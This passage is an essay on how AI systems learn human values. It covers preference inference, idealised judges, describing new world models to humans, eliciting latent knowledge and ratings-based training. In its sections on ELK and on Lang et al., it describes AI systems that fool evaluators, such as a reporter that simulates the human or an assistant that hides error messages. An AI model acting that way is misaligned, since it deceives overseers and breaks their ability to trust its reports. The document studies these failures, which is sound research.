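A wrong conclusion can lead to a large loss. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and she values one option at 1 and the other at −1. An AI that always gives her the antibiotic loses nothing if she wants it, and 2 if she wants rest. An AI that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

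Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner turns a program for "wants A, chooses well" into one for "wants B, chooses badly" and adds very little length. They also argue that some empty explanations, such as a planner that ignores what the person wants, are simpler than any realistic account of human biases. These results are partly informal, since a program's length depends on the programming language.

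Economists and computer scientists already knew that different wants can explain the same behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, and experiments in changed environments may help them rule out such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder, because it can remain even if the AI knows what a person would do in every environment.

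In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related ambiguity, in which a person's choices may not reveal whether she is biased or her world is different. Suppose two treatments work 60% and 20% of the time, and a patient notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes. To her, the treatments seem to work 80% and 60% of the time. Her choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased patient whose treatments do work that often, so an AI that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which patient made them.

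They also found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results more heavily the surer she already is. The AI makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives it up, while a biased user who started out confident enough keeps choosing it. But they assume that every user wants successes. Someone might keep choosing a failing option because she likes it for another reason, and the test would wrongly classify her as biased.

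Researchers usually get an answer by assuming something about either the wants or the planner. In one example from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that a player who is serving wants to win the game makes it easier to identify what she believes about her chances. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) starts from assumptions about how a person learns to choose. If her average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero, her choices reveal her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If she also makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, as the formula above describes for a positive β, researchers can limit the error in their estimate of her preferences.

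An AI could also ask the patient what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that when two possible worlds leave identical records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them. Reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds. But a statement is also behaviour that the AI has to interpret. If the patient says she takes antibiotics to get well, the AI must assume that she is sincere and knows her own aims before it can infer her aim from what she says.

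People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share some normative assumptions, which designers could build into an AI. That would be sensible, but the assumptions would come from the designers' understanding of people, not from the behaviour the AI observes.

### How much each correction assumes

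The philosopher Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have failed to see how different its roles can be. The usual corrections differ in how much they assume about value, and the table orders them roughly from least to most.

| Correction | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Correct a false belief about a means | Her aim counts for more than her choice of means |
| Show her accurately what the outcome is like | A desire for the real outcome counts for more than a desire for an imagined one |
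| Make her calm, or have her picture the effects vividly | She judges better in that state than in others |
| Remove a desire she wishes she didn't have | Her wish counts for more than the desire |
| Make her preferences coherent | Consistency is worth the loss of some preferences, and a rule can say which |
| Give her empathy or impartiality | Other people's interests should move her, even if they don't now |

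Bernard Williams gave a standard example of a mistake about means. A man wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. Jurjako thinks the man has no reason to drink because an informed version of him wouldn't want to. Regan Reitsma, one of his critics, thinks the informed version is unnecessary because the man's actual desire for a gin and tonic and the facts about the glass already explain why he shouldn't drink. On either account, a designer only has to assume that the man cares about the gin and not about emptying this particular glass.

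Reitsma also warns that further reflection can destroy the desire it was supposed to serve. If the man thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened ever to drink in a bar. Jurjako answers that idealization needn't put the man through this, because his informed version can advise him, as in Railton's account. Jurjako borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a man loses a squash match so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the furious man to leave the court, because he might hit his opponent if he went any closer.

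Logic alone doesn't determine which preference to give up to make a person's preferences coherent. When someone's preferences among three pizza toppings run in a circle, reversing any one of them breaks the circle, and each reversal puts a different topping first. If the person would fix the inconsistency herself once she noticed it, and always in the same way, the designer has to assume much less. This is why the order in the table is only approximate.

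Empathy and impartiality should come last because they can give a person concerns she doesn't have. If she already wants to be more considerate, as Rosati's blunt friend might, making her more empathetic needs about as much justification as removing a desire she doesn't want. If she doesn't, the designer has to decide that the stranger matters, as anyone who uses Firth's observer does at the start. Reflective judgments can include only the first two corrections, but this leaves conflicts within the person unresolved.

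### The values in a star rating

An AI can predict star ratings without any theory of the patient's mistakes. But if it then uses the expected ratings as utilities, it assumes that people want whatever they rate more highly. In the formula for the patient's choices, this means assuming that β is positive. This assumption is also normative, and it is a poor one for a patient who rates a useless prescription above no prescription.

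Designers make further value judgments when they collect the ratings. A clinic that surveys its patients never asks the stranger who caught the resistant infection, so her month in hospital has no effect on the results. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a 2026 paper by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, makes the similar point that an AI "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to cover.

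The form of the question matters as well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers often make people choose between options they can't compare. Suppose one outcome is better for the patient's health, another is fairer to the stranger, and she has no view on how to trade one against the other. If she has to pick, she may discard the options that are worse in every respect and then decide by some secondary consideration, or partly at random. The AI would treat her pick as a preference. Letting her answer "I can't compare them" would avoid this error, but it wouldn't give the AI a ranking.

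Combining the answers requires another choice. Suppose five people rate one outcome 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 stars, and all five rate another outcome 4 stars. The first outcome has the higher median, 5 to 4, but the second has the higher mean, 4 to 3.4. Neither statistic is neutral, because the median doesn't reflect how unhappy the two dissatisfied people are, and using the mean treats a star as worth the same to everyone.

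Defenders of actual ratings can reply that these decisions are few and easy to publish, and that the designers don't know in advance how people will answer. This is an advantage, because critics can repeat the survey with different people or a different question and see what changes. But it only makes the designers' values easier to examine, without removing them. A designer who relies on actual ratings has also decided that the patient's judgment should count even when she is wrong about a fact the AI knows.

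### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want to avoid both extrapolation and aggregated ratings. They propose that every AI should meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. Cultures could still differ in matters such as language and manners, and in real trade-offs between values, such as growth and conservation.

Of the four parts of the floor, competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how the AI pursues it. The AI solves the user's problem as well as it can within those constraints, and declines if no solution satisfies them. This rules out even lies that help people. A patient who has too much confidence in a treatment may take it more reliably, so an AI that optimized only for results would learn to exaggerate. Because honesty is a constraint rather than one good among others, no benefit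 can outweigh it, although the AI may still choose what to emphasize and when to mention it.

Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition. They answer the charge of cultural bias by pointing to external benchmarks, which don't depend on what a population prefers. They judge a claim's accuracy against reality, the competence of advice by its results, and its honesty against the AI's own estimates. They judge lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone.

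This answer works for measurement, since auditors can check an AI's factual claims much more easily than its predictions about an omniscient judge. But a benchmark for accuracy doesn't show that accuracy matters more than comfort. Kazeev and Phan appeal to reflective judgment when they defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. The floor avoids repeating the extrapolation for every question, but someone still had to judge what people would endorse on reflection.

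The strictness of the constraints is also a compromise. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI write a persuasive sales pitch, because users would abandon an AI that objected to every pitch, but they would not let it invent a testimonial. They hope to raise the standard over time. If a law makes an AI leave something out, they recommend that it omit no more than the law requires and disclose the omission where the law allows. If a law requires it to assert something false, it can't satisfy all the constraints unless it is free to stay silent.

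Lawfulness is the weakest of the four as a source of values, because officials can apply a bad law predictably and to everyone. Kazeev and Phan give the physical punishment of children as an example of a widespread practice that AI shouldn't endorse, and report that it remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. The evidence that it harms children gives an AI a reason to advise against it only if its measure of competence includes the child's health as well as the parent's goal.

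The same gap appears in the antibiotic case. If competence means achieving the patient's goal of getting well without side effects, the harmless prescription (w₂) gets the same score as the one that puts the stranger in hospital (w₄). A doctor can prescribe lawfully and honestly in both. To separate them, designers have to count the stranger's health as part of a competent result, and none of the four benchmarks requires this.

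In the case of Ana and Ben's medicine, an AI could describe every outcome accurately, explain its choice honestly and follow the law, and still not know whether to give Ben all the medicine or divide it between them. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to the people concerned, so the AI would need to know whose judgment to predict.

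## Describing a new world to a human judge

Once designers have chosen a judge, someone has to describe the outcome to her. The AI describes it in the terms of its new world model, and she may have no concepts for them. A complete description would also be too long. Reading a billion numbers at one per second would take her almost 32 years, and she still might not know whether anyone had been hurt. She therefore judges a briefing, which omits most of the outcome and describes the rest using concepts she already has.

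A briefing is itself an abstraction. Let b(w) be the briefing that the AI writes about outcome w. If the judge learns about w only from the briefing, then

P(Y|w) = P(Y|b(w)).

Two outcomes with the same briefing always fall in the same cell, whatever she values. The AI consults her to find out which differences it can ignore, but it has to ignore most of them to write the briefing. Idealization can therefore assume its result through how outcomes are described, as well as through the values that enter with the choice of procedure.

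A simulated human mind also needs facts described in human terms, so simulating the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Firth's observer is omniscient by definition but otherwise a normal human being, so an AI that predicts her reactions has to decide which concepts she uses to think about what she knows.

### Two true briefings

Suppose an AI has to choose an anaesthetic. In its old world model, patients were either awake or unconscious. The new one has no such division. It contains a brain process, P, which accompanies pain in people who are awake. P sometimes also occurs in patients who respond to nothing and remember nothing afterwards, while other patients move by reflex without it. Three outcomes are possible, and the patient remembers nothing in any of them:

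- a₁: she lies still, and P does not occur.
- a₂: she lies still, and P occurs.
- a₃: her arm jerks, and P does not occur.

One briefing describes what a nurse in the room would notice. The judge takes movement as a sign of pain, so she objects only to a₃. Another briefing covers whether the brain activity that accompanies pain in waking people occurred. After reading it, she objects only to a₂.

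| Outcome | Verdict after the briefing on behaviour | Verdict after the briefing on brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | good | good |
| a₂ | good | bad |
| a₃ | bad | good |
| Cells | {a₁, a₂}, {a₃} | {a₁, a₃}, {a₂} |

Both briefings are true and the judge's values are the same, but neither partition is finer than the other. Averaging the verdicts with equal weights would merge a₂ and a₃, even though both briefings separate them.

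A longer briefing with both facts would let the judge distinguish all three outcomes. But she would want to know whether the patient in a₂ was in pain. The AI could describe P as pain that the patient forgot, or as signals that never reached her awareness, and the judge's verdict may well depend on which description it uses. The new model contains P and its effects but nothing labelled "pain" or "awareness", so it doesn't determine which description is right.

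Designers could instead explain what P does and let her decide whether it counts as pain. This is better because she would be extending her own concept. It works if a few facts about P are enough, but someone still has to choose those facts.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth describes a more extreme omission in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The AI hasn't yet learned that this matters, so it doesn't draw her attention to it, and she ranks that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. Pictures from a few other worlds show mass graves, probably in news reports, and she ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

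The obvious correction is to base the AI's goal on what happens instead of what the human judge believes. Wentworth agrees that people care about what happens. Someone may hope that a man who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, even if she will never find out. But her hope is about the man and his happiness, which are parts of her own world model. She infers them from what she sees and hears rather than observing them directly, so statisticians would call them latent variables. The pointers problem is to determine which variables in the AI's world model, if any, correspond to her latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

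Some variables in her world model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, the AI can either use her world model and make bad predictions, or use its own, in which her wish refers to nothing.

Trees are a much easier case than ghosts. They form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognize what "tree" refers to. Pain under anaesthesia may be harder than trees but easier than ghosts.

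People sometimes find a replacement for something that turns out not to exist. Someone who left food for her grandmother's ghost might decide that what mattered was remembering her grandmother, or she might stop leaving food. The choice she would endorse depends on her values, so the AI needs her judgment again, and it has to explain that ghosts don't exist in a way she understands.

Wentworth also considers having her rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. She would then have to predict their effects herself, but she can't think through all the consequences, and her world model may be too inaccurate. Some actions may not even fit into it, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Her choices also won't show how much she values the happiness of people they never affect.

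A fully informed judge would know about the genocide, but if she depends on the AI's briefing, she will know about it only if the AI includes it. It probably would, since an AI can learn from human writing that people care about genocide. Human writing is much less help with something like P, which no earlier world model contained.

### Enlarging the judge's mind

If the new world is too complex for a human mind to understand, designers could imagine a judge with a larger mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the demand for full information literally and imagines a version of himself, called "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. This judge can think directly in the terms of the new world model, so nobody needs to describe the world to him.

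Galaxy Joe shows ordinary Joe his ideal world. It consists of elaborate patterns of light that bounce between microscopic machines and compute something ordinary Joe has no concept of. The closest comparison galaxy Joe can offer is happiness, although he doubts the thing is conscious. Ordinary Joe could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him this would be a terrible mistake.

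Ordinary Joe can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or become an alien with a human past. Going through the same enlargement would convince him, but so might brainwashing. Carlsmith compares this to an owner deciding whether to put her dog down, who would hardly think that a galaxy-sized version of the dog should make the decision.

A person, unlike a dog, can say beforehand which changes to her mind she would trust. But she would have to rely on a description, in her present concepts, of the mind she would end up with. Galaxy Joe's reasons have the same problem, because ordinary Joe can't understand them well enough to accept or reject them.

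Enlargement also doesn't remove the need for a translation. If designers add knowledge of P to a patient's mind, they have to connect it to her dislike of pain, leave it unconnected, or teach her about it in a way that influences whether she makes the connection. Whether her enlarged self objects to a₂ will depend partly on which they do.

The objection is weaker for small changes. Someone who takes a course in neuroscience learns new concepts but is still recognizably herself, and she can explain to her friends why she changed her mind about anaesthetics. A judge like her can speak for the person she was, but she still needs briefings on everything the course didn't cover.

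### Letting the judge ask questions

A judge can question an expert without becoming one. Similarly, perhaps the patient's informed self could keep a human mind and ask the AI about whatever seems important.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show under each plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks perfect in the video. The AI must have represented the swap in some form, since it predicted the video correctly, so people could try to train a reporter, an added part of the AI that answers questions about what it knows.

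They would train it on cases in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get every such case right:

- The direct translator finds the variables in the AI's world model that correspond to the human concept. For example, the AI may track what is at each point in space, and the translator converts this into "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
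- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator differ when a plan fools people, because the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. The human simulator can even do better in training, since it reproduces any mistakes in the human answers.

The direct translator, like de Blanc's map, takes states of the new model to states of the old one, so the questions still depend on the kind of map they were supposed to make unnecessary. The judge can rely on the answer to "Was the patient in pain?" only if something has already connected "pain" to the right variables in the AI's model.

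Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. AI assistants could teach people more science so they could label harder cases. But the AI may learn things during training that human science, even with this help, would need far more computation to discover. People might then adopt the AI's own world model, but if that model no longer contains diamonds or robbers, they couldn't use it to answer questions about them.

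Designers could also penalize complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of a whole human mind. This works only while translating the AI's world model is simpler than modelling a human mind. The translation can become more complicated as the world model grows, while the human mind stays the same size, so for a large enough world model the penalty could favour the simulator.

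Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and an agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will simulate the evaluator.

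The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad result, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings. It also assumes that the human and the AI share the same variables, so every question refers to something in the AI's world model. Even then, an honest answer isn't guaranteed. Friedl and colleagues point out that when a question refers to nothing in the AI's model, it's unclear what an honest answer would be.

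Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid such questions. They want reliable answers only where someone who understood the situation would find the right answer unambiguous. To illustrate the boundary, they imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should confirm that there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the AI should say that there was no miasma. These answers are sensible, but the first could still lead someone to air out the room when she should be avoiding her guests.

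They hope that plain questions will be enough, because nobody has to judge the distant future today. A person can ask whether possible versions of herself tomorrow are safe, fed and healthy, and choose the one she would most trust to decide for her. That version chooses a successor in the same way. After many steps, a much wiser delegate evaluates the long-term consequences. Meanwhile, the AI keeps people safe and preserves their options.

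This avoids the leap to galaxy Joe, since each person only has to evaluate someone much like herself. But small errors can accumulate. If each choice had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a hundred choices would all go right only about 37% of the time. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and reply that people who grow and learn without AI face it too. They also warn that someone who looks only one day ahead could miss a subtle manipulation that changes her values without any immediate sign.

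Delegation is most useful for decisions that can wait. A surgeon who needs an anaesthetic this afternoon, for example, can't wait for a wiser delegate to decide whether P matters.

### Concepts that carry over

Designers could also write briefings only in concepts that are sure to have a counterpart in the new world model. Wentworth and Lorell work out when one agent can be sure of this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

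- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives its temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one.

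The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent variable also meets the mediation condition. Alice can then guarantee that her latent variable is a function of his, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, then Λ is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it too. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's variable can be a function of each only if it meets the redundancy condition.

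The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

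For a briefing, this means that if the assumptions hold, an AI that models a gas only as molecules still has a variable or combination of variables that determines the temperature. The AI would still have to find the function from those variables to the temperature and work out that "temperature" is the word for it.

Not every pair of observables has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two become independent once we know the value of some quantity that each of them determines. The AI's old and new world models may also make different predictions, since the AI usually replaces a model because the new one predicts better. They may still agree about everyday observations, and the theorem applies there.

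Even a perfect translation doesn't show that anyone values the concept, because mediation and redundancy concern only what predicts what. The temperature of a gas cloud in an empty galaxy may meet both conditions, but hardly anyone cares about it. A widow may care a great deal whether a ring is the one her husband gave her or a perfect copy, even if neither she nor the AI will ever observe any difference.

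P can fail the redundancy condition in the same way. Let X₁ be a brain scan during surgery and X₂ be what the patient reports afterwards. She reports no memories whether or not P occurred, so X₂ doesn't determine P. If X₁ and X₂ are instead scans of two different parts of the brain, P may well be natural, but the guarantee covers P only as a pattern of brain activity and doesn't settle whether that pattern is painful.

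### What people can rate without a briefing

Actual ratings avoid much of the description problem. A patient who rates a video call took part in it, so nobody has to describe it to her. Her rating can also reflect things she has no concept of. Someone who had never heard of viruses could still say how bad a week of flu was. If the AI knows which strain each person had, it can learn that one strain leads to worse ratings than another, even though no patient could tell them apart.

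People experience only part of an outcome and fill in the rest from their beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume that the installation worked, so training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. The paper proves that when the state of the world determines what the user sees, an AI that is optimal by her ratings but not by her real preferences must make its work look better than it is, sacrifice something she values to make a good impression, or both.

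Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct such ratings by modelling what the rater believed. Let λᵢ(w) be how strongly feature i is present in outcome w, εᵢ(w) how strongly she believes it is present, and vᵢ how much she values it. Then

rating of w = Σᵢ εᵢ(w) vᵢ, and value of w = Σᵢ λᵢ(w) vᵢ.

An AI that knows the features and her beliefs can try to work out each vᵢ from the ratings, and then calculate the value of the real outcome. In one of their examples, a programmer rates pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. If she never notices a flaw in any piece, her ratings are the same whatever she thinks of flaws, and the AI might even infer that she likes them. The grouping rule would merge flawed code with sound code, whereas with this method the AI can at least tell that it doesn't know what she thinks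 of flaws.

The AI can sometimes learn how much a flaw matters to a judge from a single case where she notices it. Suppose she gives −3 to working code with a flaw she notices, and 2 to code that she believes merely works. The difference implies that the flaw is worth −5 to her. If the AI knows that the second piece of code has the same flaw, it can lower that piece's value from 2 to −3.

This correction needs an accurate account of the rater's concepts and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that the AI can use its own features instead under two conditions. A single linear function must convert the AI's features into the rater's, both for what is true of each outcome and for what she believes about it, and her ratings must then leave no ambiguity about the values. That function is again a translation between world models, although the AI doesn't have to know it explicitly.

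The AI faces the full description problem again when it considers outcomes unlike any that people have rated. It could extrapolate from old ratings but, as with carbon-13, more than one extrapolation fits them. It could ask people in advance, but someone would have to decide what to include in the pictures, text or simulation they are shown. Or it could bring the outcome about and collect ratings afterwards, which is reasonable for a new style of chatbot answer but not for anything irreversible. Even people who have lived through an outcome can't always judge it. For example, a patient who lay still while P occurred will remember nothing on waking and give the anaesthetist a high rating.
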